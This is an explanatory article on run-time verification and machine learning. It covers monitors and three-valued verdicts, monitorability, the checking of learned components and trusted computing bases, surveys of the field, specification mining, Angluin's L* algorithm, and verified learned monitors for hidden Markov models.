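# Machine learning for run-time verification, and the testing of machine learning

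## What run-time verification, testing and learned components are

Run-time verification checks software and other engineered systems by observing them as they run. A separate program, the monitor, reads a record of the system's behaviour and compares it with a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers use it alongside two older methods: testing, which tries the system on chosen inputs before release, and formal proof, which establishes mathematically that a model of the system cannot break a rule. Engineers train machine learning models to do part of the checking, and they also have to check systems that contain trained models, such as a car whose neural network detects pedestrians.

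### Specifications, traces and monitors

A specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. A trace is the recorded sequence of events or states from one run. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. A monitor can work online, while the system runs, or offline, from stored logs.

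In a standard example from the programming language Java, a program walks through a list using an object called an iterator. The iterator's `hasNext` operation returns true if another item remains, and its `next` operation returns that item. A program that calls `next` when no items remain tries to read past the end of the list. The specification therefore requires the program to call `hasNext` and get true before each call to `next`. A monitor for this rule needs four states and starts in the one named "unknown".

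| Current state | After `hasNext` | After `next` |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | "more" if the answer is true, "none" if it is false | error |
| more | no change | unknown |
| none | no change | error |
| error | no change | no change |

On the trace `hasNext` (true), `next`, `hasNext` (true), `next`, `hasNext` (false), the monitor passes through the states *more*, *unknown*, *more* and *unknown*, and stops in *none*, with no violation. On the shorter trace `hasNext` (true), `next`, `next`, it goes to *more*, back to *unknown*, and then to *error*. If the list in this second run had two items, both calls to `next` would return the right item, and a test that compared only the program's output would pass. The monitor would still report the violation, which is useful because the same code would fail on a list with one item.

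Instrumentation is the mechanism that delivers events to the monitor. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019), in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, list the usual choices: read the logs that the system already writes, insert reporting code into the program, intercept its calls to libraries, or take events from the environment in which it runs. The choice matters because a monitor can check only what the instrumentation records.

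### The third verdict

The first trace ended without a violation, but "satisfied" would be a premature verdict, since the very next event could be a forbidden call to `next`. A monitor therefore needs a third verdict, "not yet known". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give the exact rule for choosing among the three. They work with specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about what happens always, eventually, next, or until something else happens:

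- The verdict is false if no continuation of the trace satisfies the specification.
- It is true if every continuation does.
- In all other cases it is inconclusive.

One of their examples can produce all three verdicts. The specification is that a program starts no new thread (a strand of work that runs in parallel) until it has called its initialisation routine. The verdict is inconclusive at first, then becomes false if a thread starts first or true if the initialisation call comes first. Both of these verdicts are final, so monitoring can stop once either is reached.

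The verdict is harder to compute than it looks because its definition refers to all possible continuations. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) discusses the formula "a holds at some point, or a fails to hold at some point". Every run satisfies it, so the verdict is true before the first event arrives. At that stage each half is inconclusive on its own, and most other pairs of inconclusive halves form an inconclusive whole. A tool therefore cannot work out the verdict by combining the verdicts of the parts. Amjad and colleagues instead give each part a set of traces and combine the sets.

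### Rules that no finite trace can settle

For some specifications, a monitor can only ever give the third verdict. The table shows what a finite trace can establish about five rules.

| Rule | Can a finite trace show that it holds? | Can a finite trace show that it fails? |
|---|---|---|
| p never happens | no | yes |
| p happens at some point | yes | no |
| p does not happen until the initialisation call, which does come | yes | yes |
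| p happens again and again without end | no | no |
| p happens only finitely often | no | no |

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof for the last row. If a monitor outputs "true" after some finite trace, the run could continue with p at every step, which would make the verdict wrong. If it outputs "false", the trace so far contains only finitely many p's, and the run could continue without another, which would also make the verdict wrong.

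Bauer and colleagues call a specification monitorable if, after any finite trace, some further events could still lead to a definite verdict. Many ordinary requirements are not monitorable. For example, no finite trace can show whether "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" holds, because a pending request may still be acknowledged and a later one may never be. Adding a deadline makes the requirement monitorable, but also stricter. If the acknowledgement must come within five seconds, a monitor can report a violation once five seconds pass without one.

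The problem is common in practice. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a survey of specifications that software designers use. For 43 of them (44%), the monitor was a single-state machine that always outputs "inconclusive". The other 54 were monitorable, and their monitors were small, with about as many states as the formula had symbols.

A monitor can sometimes still give a less ambitious answer. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) replaces true and false with five degrees of satisfaction. In its example, a drone must remain stable throughout its mission. The degrees range from "always stable" at best to "never stable" at worst. In the three between them, the drone is unstable only finitely often, both stable and unstable infinitely often, or stable only finitely often. After a shaky take-off, an ordinary monitor outputs "false"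 for the rest of the flight. The five-valued monitor rules out only the best degree, then also rules out the worst once the drone steadies. All the formulas from the earlier experiment become monitorable on this scale, although no finite trace can separate the three middle degrees.

Researchers do not agree on one definition of monitorability. Aceto and colleagues give the example "failure never occurs and success eventually does". A monitor can catch every failure, but a run that continues forever with neither failure nor success also breaks the rule, and no monitor can report that. Some definitions count the rule as monitorable and others exclude it. Aceto and colleagues propose treating monitorability as a scale of guarantees. Every monitor must be sound, so any definite verdict it gives is correct. Toolmakers should state separately whether a monitor also finds all violations or only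 some.

### Run-time verification beside testing and proof

Formal proof covers the most runs. In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. In theorem proving, people build a mathematical argument, usually with the help of software. Either method can rule out a violation that would happen once in a billion runs. But the result applies to a model, and the real system may differ from it. Leucker notes in an article for *ERCIM News* that a program verified in advance can still go wrong when it runs, because of a compiler bug or a mismatch with its environment. Large systems are also hard to verify because the number of states grows explosively with the system's size.

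Testing uses the real system, and it scales. Its evidence covers only the inputs that someone chose, and testing usually ends at release. It also needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct, and a good oracle is often hard to find for learned components.

Run-time verification also checks the real system on the inputs that actually arrive, and needs no model of its internals. It takes less computation than model checking because it only has to decide whether one trace is permitted, while model checking has to decide this for every trace the model can produce. However, it covers only the runs it observes, and a plain monitor reports a violation only once it has occurred. The monitor also uses some of the running system's time and memory. It only detects violations, so designers must decide separately what the system should do after an alarm.

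Run-time verification differs little from testing. Ahrendt and colleagues observe that both check behaviour, and that testing also involves creating test cases. The same monitor can serve as the oracle during testing and then stay in the released product, which Leucker and Schallhart call "testing forever".

The field grew out of frustration with older methods. Around 2000, model checkers at NASA's Ames Research Center could handle Java programs with a few million states but failed on larger ones. Havelund and Roşu (2001), in *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer*, describe the tool they built in response. It inserts reporting code into a compiled program and checks the resulting events against temporal formulas. It also looks for signs of deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever, by recording the order in which threads take locks (a lock gives one thread exclusive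 use of some data). If one thread takes lock A and then B, and another takes B and then A, the two could block each other, so the tool prints a warning even if no deadlock occurred in that run.

In a 90,000-line program that controlled a planetary rover, the deadlock check found a potential deadlock that testing had missed. Havelund and Roşu acknowledge that some of the check's warnings describe deadlocks that can never happen. They presented the work in Paris in July 2001, at the first workshop on runtime verification, which gave the field its name.

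### Learned components

A learned component, such as the pedestrian detector in a car, is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. The detector's makers collect images, label the ones that contain people, and run an algorithm that adjusts the millions of numerical weights in a neural network until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. The methods above are poorly suited to such components.

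One difficulty is that a learned component has no design to inspect. A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code to a requirement, but training sets a network's weights, and no particular weight corresponds to "recognise a person on crutches". Researchers can often work out afterwards what parts of a network respond to, but nobody planned those responses in advance.

The specification is often missing too. The iterator rule can be stated precisely in one sentence, but no comparable sentence defines, in terms of pixels, which images contain a pedestrian. The difficulty of writing one is a main reason for using machine learning. Proofs about neural networks exist, but they need a rule that can be stated mathematically.

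Behaviour also depends on data. Running the same training code on different images produces a different detector, and a measured accuracy of 99% holds for images like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data encountered in use and the data used for training or calibration. For example, if a detector was trained on images of dry summer streets, its error rate may rise when it snows, even though the software has not changed.

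These difficulties also affect monitoring, because the trace may not record the fact the monitor needs. As Bollig (2026) puts it abstractly in *Runtime Verification*, no monitor can distinguish runs with a fault from runs without one if both produce the same observations. A car that logs "no pedestrian detected" makes the same entry whether the road is empty or the network missed a person. To check the rule "brake for every pedestrian", a monitor would need a source of information besides this log, such as a second sensor.

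A system with a learned component can still be checked against exact rules, even when no exact rule defines what the component should output. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) describes a monitor for systems in which several language models work on shared data. The monitor checks for faults in the order of the models' reads and writes, not in the text they write. For example, it can detect that one agent read a value twice and got different results because another agent changed it in between. The monitor checks a completed history, so it does not need the third verdict, and a machine-checked proof shows that it matches its specification.

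Most monitors for learned components cannot be this exact, and they make two kinds of error. A missed alarm is a violation that the monitor fails to report, and a false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no violation. Making a monitor more sensitive usually reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. False alarms are a particular problem when violations are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 runs contain a violation, and a monitor catches 18 of them but also raises an alarm on 1% of the other runs. It then raises about 100 false alarms and 18 true ones. Roughly 85% of its alarms are false, so operators may start to ignore them.

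An adaptive system changes its own behaviour, or is retrained, after it enters service. Leucker and Schallhart expected in 2008 that run-time verification would become a major technique for such systems, because their behaviour depends on the environment, changes over time, and is hard to analyse in advance. The iterator monitor would still work if the program around it changed every night, because its rule refers only to two operations. But a test report on the pedestrian detector covers only the network that was tested, so it does not carry over to a retrained one.

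## The two directions: learning as the tool and learning as the thing checked

A trained model can be a tool for checking or the thing checked. Two questions separate these directions:

- Which artefact came out of training?
- Which artefacts must be right for the conclusion to hold?

An artefact here is anything that contributes to a verdict, such as the system, the specification, the monitor or a proof. If an artefact could be badly wrong without anything else catching the error, the conclusion rests on that artefact, and it belongs to the trusted computing base.

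A proof checker is a small program that inspects every step of a proof. If a model proposes ten proofs of a property and nine contain a mistake, the checker rejects those nine and accepts the tenth. The mistakes waste time, but the conclusion is still correct. If another model instead predicts directly whether a property holds and is right 95% of the time, one verdict in twenty is wrong, and nothing shows which one. Both models are tools for checking, but we have to trust only the predictor, because the proof checker catches the other model's mistakes.

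| What came out of training | Example | What the conclusion rests on | Role of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | the iterator monitor | specification, monitor, instrumentation | none |
| a helper whose output an exact tool checks | a model that proposes proofs | specification, exact tool | tool |
| the checker | a monitor trained on old logs | the trained monitor | tool |
| the system | a pedestrian detector under test | test oracle, choice of tests | thing checked |
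| the checker and the system | a trained monitor that watches a trained controller | the trained monitor | both |

### Hard cases

Whether learning is the tool or the thing checked depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Suppose a bank trains a monitor on a year of logs from hand-written payment software. When the bank uses the monitor to conclude that tonight's payments ran normally, learning is the tool. But the bank should also ask how many faults the monitor misses, and then the monitor is the thing checked.

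Static analysers, which look for bugs in a program's text without running it, often raise more warnings than developers can read. *ML + FV = ♡?* (Amrani, Lúcio and Bibal, 2018) describes classifiers that pick out the warnings worth acting on. Such a filter needs more trust than it seems to, because if it discards a warning about a real bug and developers read only the warnings it passes on, the bug stays in the program, however good the analyser is.

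Learning is more clearly the thing checked when a solver proves a property of a neural network. Engineers write the network's arithmetic as a set of constraints, add the constraint that the property fails, and run the solver to find a solution. Any solution is an input on which the network breaks the property, and anyone can confirm this by running the network. If no solution exists, the property holds for every input in the chosen range, provided that the solver and the translation are right. The solver may also contain learned parts. Amrani and colleagues describe solvers that learn by trial and error which variable to try next. A bad choice slows the search but does not change the answer, so there is no need to trust these parts.

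The two directions meet when a learned model checks a learned system. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes a 2021 method for checking recurrent neural networks, which read their input step by step. An algorithm learns a small state machine that imitates the network, and the method looks for violations in this copy. It then checks each violation against the network. If the network behaves correctly, the copy was inaccurate and the algorithm refines it. A confirmed violation is therefore a real fault in the network, but the method can miss faults that the copy lacks. Similarly, a learned monitor may raise no alarm when the learned controller it watches is at fault. If both learned from the same data, they may fail on the same inputs.

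When a shield, a hand-written rule, blocks a learned agent's unsafe actions, learning is the thing checked. Safety then doesn't depend on trusting the agent, but it may depend on trusting the shield's inputs. In one system that Newcomb and Ochoa review, the shield replaces each unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one, and the system's developers proved that this keeps the agent safe. But the shield gets the positions of obstacles from an object detector trained on a handful of labelled images. If the detector puts an obstacle in the wrong place, the shield may allow a collision.

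Language models can also write the specification. Suppose a model reads the requirement "acknowledge every request within five seconds" and produces a formula that exempts requests during a restart. An ordinary monitor then checks each run against exactly that formula. Its verdict that a run satisfied the formula does not depend on the language model, but the conclusion that the system met the requirement depends on the model's translation unless someone compares the formula with the requirement. If an engineer does so and removes the exemption, the conclusion depends on the engineer's reading of the requirement instead. Learning is a tool here, whether or not the monitored system is learned.

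The last case falls outside both directions. A simulator built for testing can stage events that are rare in recorded driving, such as a goat on the road. The engineering blog Foretellix suggested in 2016 that developers could use the same simulator to train the car's model. During training, the simulator does not check whether the model is correct, so there is no conclusion to trust. However, scenarios used for training can no longer show how the model handles new situations. If a team trains on 800 of its 1,000 staged scenarios, only the other 200 can be used for that test.

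### How surveys have divided the field

The 2016 post listed three topics that could be called "ML and verification": verifying systems that contain machine learning, training such systems with verification tools, and using machine learning to help verify anything, for example by grouping similar failures or increasing test coverage. The post described learned systems as ones that "have a resume but no spec". The list was one engineer's, while later surveys searched the literature systematically, and most covered a single direction.

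Amrani and colleagues surveyed learning as a tool. In September 2017 they searched the main academic search engines for a long list of terms, stopping after ten pages of results on each. They kept 168 of the 264 papers they collected, and used 53 of those to define the uses of learning in their catalogue. In most uses, a model only picks a strategy or a helpful fact, and an exact algorithm does the rest. In a few papers, researchers tried to have a model learn the whole verdict. Amrani and colleagues thought this might become feasible with enough data, but warned that more powerful models are harder to interpret, which is a problem when safety-critical software needs a justification that people can follow. They left out techniques that execute the system, which excludes run-time verification.

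Stock, Dunkelau and Mashkoor (2025), in *Application of AI to formal methods*, mapped the same direction. In late 2023 they searched four databases for works with an AI term and a formal-methods term in the title, the abstract and the keywords. This gave 1,492 results, many of them irrelevant. Papers on verifying AI, which they call "the other direction", were part of the problem because they use much the same vocabulary. Screening left 89 works. Following citations backwards and forwards for five rounds raised the number to 540, and a second screening cut it to 457. Stock and colleagues then kept only 2019 to 2023 and removed two works that merely provided data, which left 189:

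| Area of formal methods | Works |
|---|---|
| theorem proving | 85 |
| SAT solving (can some choice of true and false values satisfy a formula?) | 45 |
| synthesis (writing or repairing formal models and specifications) | 19 |
| model checking | 18 |
| SMT solving (the same question with numbers and data structures added) | 13 |
| other | 9 |

Most of these works use learning in the way that needs the least trust, with a formal tool checking whatever the AI finds. The main exception is a group of five papers in which a model directly predicts whether a formula can be satisfied. However, the literature search ended in 2023 and found little use of large language models.

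The table has no row for run-time verification, but this is weak evidence of how much work exists. The search terms printed in the preprint version, *Application of AI to formal methods* (2024), include "model check", "SAT" and "specification", but no term for monitoring.

Research on checking learned systems started later. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) noted that established formal methods covered only software without learned parts, and that researchers had only recently begun to extend them. Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for papers published between 2020 and June 2025, found 916, and kept 46. Of these, 27 used mathematical analysis or constraint solvers to work out what a network can output, nine used model checking, and seven used run-time verification. The other three used shields, safety scores for states, or estimates of the risk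 of a violation. Most of the networks were small or medium-sized, and only seven papers explicitly discussed their limitations.

Newcomb and Ochoa excluded studies that verify code written by a machine learning model. The two questions support this choice, because the model was trained but the code it wrote is ordinary software.

These counts cannot show which direction is larger, because the searches differ in years, terms and strictness. The searches also probably all miss work on trained monitors that check ordinary software as it runs. Such work falls outside the survey by Amrani and colleagues because the monitor needs the system to run. It is unlikely to match the search terms of Stock and colleagues, and it is off topic for Newcomb and Ochoa because the software is not learned.

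*Formal Methods Meet Machine Learning* (Larsen, Legay and colleagues, 2022) covers both directions. Formal methods can help learned systems gain acceptance in safety-critical uses, and learning can help formal methods handle larger problems.

### When both sides are learned

More recent work combines the two directions so closely that they may seem hard to separate. In March 2026, 23 researchers met at the Shonan Village Center in Japan to discuss foundation models in cars, drones and other computer-controlled machines. Foundation models are large models, such as language models, that people adapt to many tasks. The meeting's report, Zheng, Baruah and Thompson (2026), *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, considers both using these models to help with formal verification, for example to write specifications, and formally verifying the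 models themselves. The participants concluded that engineers should design learning and formal reasoning together.

Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University argued in a talk that AI agents have effectively solved programming, and that engineering design is next. With these agents, a single engineer could plausibly prototype a simple quadcopter, including its circuit boards and control software. Johnson expects that buyers of such machines will need other AI agents to check the designs for faults. If the designer, the product and the inspector are all learned systems, the same kind of technology is both the tool and the thing checked.

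After the meeting, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, turned its ideas into a plan called the Foundation Model Assurance Stack. It has three pillars and a run-time layer:

- In the architecture pillar, foundation models help turn sensor data into a symbolic world model, an explicit record of objects, positions and relations that other programs can check.
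- In the testing pillar, they draft test scenarios from traffic rules and accident reports. The failures that these tests reveal help engineers choose the thresholds at which a monitor should intervene.
- In the verification pillar, engineers prove properties of the parts simple enough for proof, such as the interfaces between components, and derive monitors from those properties. Foundation models may draft the monitors.
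- In the run-time layer, a monitor watches the learned controller and can block its actions or switch to a simpler, verified fallback.

A foundation model could therefore draft a monitor and also be part of the system that the monitor watches. We can then no longer separate the two directions by which artefact was trained, but it is still useful to ask what must be right. For example, Xi Zheng presented a system at the Shonan meeting that helps drones choose landing sites. A neural network describes the ground, a language model drafts safety rules, and a logic program applies the rules to the description. The conclusion that a site is safe depends on all three outputs. The system includes a review in which people can read and correct the rules before a flight. They cannot check the description of every site as the drone comes in to land, so the conclusion still depends on the network.

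Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues build their plan on this difference. A foundation model proposes something, such as a monitor or a translated program, and an independent tool checks it. If the check fails, the tool returns a counterexample for the next attempt. If the check succeeds, "trust is placed in the specification and checker", and the model stays outside the trusted computing base. The Shonan report similarly separates AI that produces certificates from AI that is itself certified. A model might translate a program and supply a proof that the translation behaves like the original. Once a checker accepts the proof, engineers can rely on that translation, but the model's next translation needs its own proof.

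This reply works only where someone can state precisely what counts as correct. No exact tool can confirm that a network has described a street correctly. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a pedestrian is missing from the world model, reasoning based on that model may be formally correct and still wrong about the street. In such cases a learned component remains in the trusted computing base, and engineers have to rely on measured error rates.

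An explicit world model may also make a system less capable. The 2016 Foretellix post discussed a similar design for a car, in which one module describes the scene in human terms and another acts on the description. According to the post, this design would make the car easier to explain but probably worse at driving. The landing system is evidence against this, since Zheng reported that it outperformed purely neural methods. But choosing a landing site is a much narrower task than driving, and the full stack is still a research plan.

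## Learning a monitor or a specification from observed behaviour

Many systems have no written specification, but they leave logs. Specification mining tries to recover the missing rules from these logs. A mining tool that reads thousands of traces of Java programs might find that a call to `hasNext` came before every call to `next`, and propose this as a rule. An engineer can then correct the rule or build a monitor from it.

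A passive learner works from a fixed set of recorded traces. An active learner chooses inputs, runs them on the system and observes the results. Both usually produce a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that accepts some traces and rejects the rest. The four-state iterator monitor is an example.

### What recorded traces leave open

Suppose a program retries failed connections, and its logs show normal runs with up to three retries. The intended rule could be "at most three retries", "at most ten" or "any number", which all fit the logs. A monitor that allows at most three raises a false alarm when a normal run makes a fourth retry, while one that allows any number never catches a program that retries forever.

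More logs of normal runs do not solve this problem, as Gold (1967) proved in *Language Identification in the Limit*. Gold's learner guesses a rule after each example it reads, and succeeds if it eventually reaches the right rule and never changes its guess again. A learner that succeeds on every rule of the form "at most n retries" must at some point guess "at most one" if it sees only runs with up to one retry. If it then sees runs with two retries, it must at some point guess "at most two", and so on for three and beyond. Every number of retries eventually appears, so these runs are also a complete set of examples for "any number of retries", yet the learner keeps changing its guess forever. No learner can therefore succeed on both "any number" and every "at most n" rule. Finite automata can express all of these rules, so no learner can succeed on finite automata in general either.

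A practical mining tool still needs a rule for separating correct behaviour from errors. It may choose the smallest automaton that fits the traces, or merge two states if similar events followed them in the logs. The boundary then depends on that rule, and the traces cannot confirm that it is correct.

Examples of violations help. If every possible trace eventually appears, correctly labelled as permitted or forbidden, a learner can list all automata from the smallest up and always guess the first that fits the traces seen so far. After finitely many wrong guesses it stays with a correct automaton, although it cannot tell when it has reached that point. This search is slow, and Pitt and Warmuth showed that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no efficient algorithm can guarantee an automaton that fits a labelled sample and stays below the square, or even the cube, of the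 smallest possible size. Real logs also contain few violations, and someone has to label them.

Logs can contain faults that nobody noticed, such as the second call to `next` without a new `hasNext` in the earlier iterator example. If many recorded runs contain this pattern, a mining tool will treat it as permitted.

A passive learner also has no information about behaviour that the traces lack. Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021), in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking*, fill these gaps from the program's source code. Their method first learns an automaton from traces. It then derives conditions from the automaton, each stating that the automaton allows every step the program can take from a given state. A model checker tests the conditions against the code. If one fails, the model checker returns a step that the automaton lacks, and the method adds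 this step to the traces and learns again. Once all the conditions hold, the automaton covers everything the program can do, including its bugs, as far as the observed variables show. A monitor built from this automaton would therefore raise no alarm on any run of the program, and could only detect that a later version or a faulty machine behaves differently.

### The L* algorithm

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an active algorithm that learns a finite automaton exactly. It uses two kinds of question:

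- A membership query asks whether one particular trace belongs to the set that the automaton should accept.
- An equivalence query presents a whole automaton and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample, a trace on which it gives the wrong result.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, calls a source that can answer both kinds a "minimally adequate teacher".

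Suppose the target is a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the last two readings of a road sensor are both "icy". The learner starts with only the list of possible readings, "dry" and "icy".

1. The learner asks about the empty trace, "dry" and "icy". None of them should raise an alarm, so its hypothesis is a one-state automaton that never does.
2. It submits this automaton as an equivalence query and gets back the counterexample "icy, icy".
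3. It adds the counterexample and its beginnings to a table, and asks about each of them with one more reading attached. The empty trace and "icy" look the same at first, since neither raises an alarm. But another icy reading leads to an alarm only after "icy", so these two traces must lead to different states. The learner adds a column to the table to record this difference.
4. It fills the new column with further membership queries.

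| Trace so far | Alarm now? | Alarm after one more icy reading? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no |
| icy | no | yes |
| icy, icy | yes | yes |
| dry | no | no |
| icy, dry | no | no |
| icy, icy, dry | no | no |
| icy, icy, icy | yes | yes |

Traces with identical answers share a state, and the table contains three different patterns of answers, so the new hypothesis has three states. The rows also give the transitions. For example, a dry reading after "icy" produces the trace "icy, dry", which has the same answers as the empty trace, so the automaton returns to its starting state. If an extended trace had shown a new pattern, the learner would have added a fourth state. A second equivalence query confirms that the automaton is correct. Learning it took eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries.

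The number of queries grows modestly with the size of the target. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove bounds for a version of the algorithm that searches each counterexample for the one useful ending. If the smallest correct automaton has m states, there are k possible readings, and the longest counterexample has length n, the learner needs at most m equivalence queries and about m² × (1 + k) + m × log₂ n membership queries. For 100 states, two readings and counterexamples of length 1,000, the bounds are 100 equivalence queries and about 31,000 membership queries. According to *Model learning* (Vaandrager, 2017), the most efficient learners in use still follow Angluin's approach.

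Membership queries alone cannot identify an automaton, because infinitely many automata fit any finite set of answers, according to notes from the University of Warsaw. Even a learner that knows a great deal about the target may need far too many queries. For example, suppose a controller has two buttons and fails after exactly one sequence of 20 presses. There are 1,048,576 such sequences, and an argument by Angluin shows that a learner may have to try all but one of them. A single equivalence query, proposing that the controller never fails, would return the failing sequence.

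### Who answers the questions

A learner can answer a membership query by running the real system, but each query has to start from the same initial state, and resetting the system can be slow or difficult. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (Frohme, 2019) gives the example of a coffee machine that breaks permanently if someone presses the button before adding water and a coffee pod. A learner has to trigger this failure to learn about it, and the next query then requires a working machine. With software, a reset may mean restarting a slow simulator. Frohme's algorithm reduces the number of resets by choosing inputs that distinguish several states in one run.

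A monitor or specification learned from running the system describes what the system does. To learn what the system should do, the learner needs answers from a person who knows the requirement or a tool that encodes it.

Equivalence queries are harder because a system whose internals are hidden might always have another state that no test has reached. Frohme notes that nobody can answer these queries in general for such a system, and that practical tools run a large number of tests instead.

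Angluin calculated how many random tests a learner needs in place of each equivalence query. Let ε be the share of traces on which the final automaton may be wrong, and δ the accepted probability that it is wrong on more than that. For the i-th query, the learner draws (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2) random traces, rounded up, and compares the automaton's result on each with the correct one. An automaton that is wrong on more than ε of traces passes all the tests in round i with probability at most δ/2^i, and these probabilities add up to at most δ over all rounds. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first round takes 369 traces and the tenth takes 993.

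That guarantee is weak for rare violations. If 20 of 10,000 runs contain a violation, as in the earlier example, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong on only 0.2% of runs, which is within the 1% limit.

### A monitor for an icy road

Exact answers to both kinds of query are possible if a mathematical model of the system exists. The example that van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, work through is a car on a road with icy patches. A hidden Markov model lists the states a system can be in, the probability of each move between them, and what the sensor shows in each state. The states are "hidden" because the monitor sees only the sensor readings. The car starts on a dry stretch and then moves as follows:

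| From | To dry | To icy | To off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0 | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| icy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| off-road | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sensor reads "dry" on a dry road and "icy" both on ice and off the road. The risk of a trace is the probability that the car is off the road, given the readings so far. After "dry, icy", the car is on ice with probability 9/10 and off the road with probability 1/10, so the risk is 1/10.

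Three histories could produce the readings "dry, icy, icy":

- The car is on ice both times: 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40.
- It is on ice and then leaves the road: 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40.
- It leaves the road at once and stays there: 1/10 × 1 = 4/40.

These add up to 22/40. The car ends off the road in the last two, which total 13/40, so the risk is 13/40 divided by 22/40, or 13/22 (about 59%).

Suppose the monitor should raise an alarm when the risk exceeds 1/4, and it follows the rule "alarm after two icy readings in a row". Only four traces of up to three readings are possible. Their risks are 0 for "dry", 1/10 for "dry, icy", 0 for "dry, icy, dry" and 13/22 for "dry, icy, icy". The monitor raises an alarm only on the last, which is the only one with a risk above 1/4, so it is correct on traces of up to three readings. In this small model it remains correct on longer traces, because a dry reading proves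 that the car is on the road, and each further icy reading raises the risk.

A correct monitor can still be wrong about whether the car has left the road. This one raises an alarm after "dry, icy, icy", although the car is still on the road in 9 of 22 cases, and raises none after "dry, icy", although the car has already left the road in one case out of ten. No monitor that receives only these readings can distinguish the cases. Van der Maas and Junges therefore count a missed alarm only if the monitor raises no alarm on a trace whose risk is above the threshold, and a false alarm only if it raises one on a trace whose risk is below it.

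### Proving a learned monitor correct

Van der Maas and Junges combine L* with the model to find such monitors automatically. Their tool answers a membership query with a risk calculation like the one above. For an equivalence query, it first tries up to 200 random traces, because early hypotheses usually contain mistakes that are easy to find. If these traces reveal no mistake, a verifier searches all traces up to a chosen length for one that the hypothesis misclassifies.

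The verifier treats this search as a game in which a player chooses the sensor reading for each step in advance, without seeing the hidden state. The model then runs, restarting from the beginning whenever its actual reading differs from the chosen one. A run that finishes without a restart has produced exactly the chosen trace, so the probability that it ends in a dangerous state is the risk of that trace. To look for missed alarms, the verifier considers only traces on which the monitor raises no alarm. If none of these traces has a risk above the threshold, the monitor has no missed alarms. A similar search checks for false alarms.

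Van der Maas and Junges prove that checking whether a monitor is correct on traces up to a fixed length is coNP-complete. A single misjudged trace shows that a monitor is wrong, and checking that trace is quick. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can always confirm a correct monitor in polynomial time.

The verifier often does much better than this worst case. In a refuelling benchmark with 132 hidden states and traces of up to ten readings, it proved in six seconds that a 31-state monitor had no missed alarms on about 10^22 traces. Longer traces can take far more time to check, even in tiny models. Checking the three-state icy-road model for false alarms took less than a second for ten readings and about 21 minutes for 25, although far fewer traces were possible than in the refuelling benchmark.

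The proofs also revealed errors that tests had missed. When van der Maas and Junges ran L* with only random tests, up to 100,000 per equivalence query, the resulting monitor missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks. All the monitors learned with the verifier were correct.

Designers can also set two thresholds and accept either verdict when the risk lies between them. This made the learned monitors two to five times smaller, which helps on devices with little memory.

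All of this assumes that the probabilistic model is known and correct, and the proof holds only for that model. If the car in fact leaves a dry road with probability 3/10 instead of 1/10, the risk after "dry, icy" is 3/10, which is above the threshold, but the monitor raises no alarm.

### When the probabilities are unknown

In practice, engineers usually have to estimate these probabilities from data. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any probabilities within the intervals would give. If the chance of leaving a dry road is somewhere between 1/20 and 3/10, the monitor reports a risk of 3/10 after "dry, icy" and raises an alarm because this exceeds the threshold of 1/4. As long as the intervals contain the true probabilities, the monitor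 never reports a lower risk than the true probabilities would give.

Each interval starts almost as wide as possible and narrows as data comes in. The method gives the old bounds the weight of a certain number of earlier observations and averages them with the new data. Suppose the bounds on the probability of leaving a dry road are 0.01 and 0.99, with the weight of 10 observations. The car then leaves the road after 9 of 90 visits to a dry stretch. The new lower bound is (10 × 0.01 + 9) / 100 = 0.091, and the new upper bound is (10 × 0.99 + 9) / 100 = 0.189. If new data contradict the old intervals, the method gives the old bounds less weight.

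Rarely visited states would keep wide intervals for a long time, so Skurka and colleagues direct the sampling. They draw test traces and calculate the lowest and highest possible risk of each. If the average gap between the two is too wide, they start new simulation runs from states that the traces with wide gaps may have reached, update the intervals and test again. The method requires a simulator that reveals the hidden states during training and can start from any of them.

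If the model has the right states, the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the amount of data grows. With a finite amount of data, they are not guaranteed to contain the true values. Experiments therefore have to show how cautious the monitors are in practice.

Skurka and colleagues compared the interval monitor with one based on an ordinary hidden Markov model learned from data. They used simulated tasks, such as estimating the risk that an aircraft landing on a runway with ground traffic will collide within a set number of steps. In a benchmark with 1,001 states, in which one robot observes another, the ordinary model underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, mostly by a little, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. In a benchmark built to contain very rare situations, the ordinary model sometimes gave a low estimate when the risk was high.

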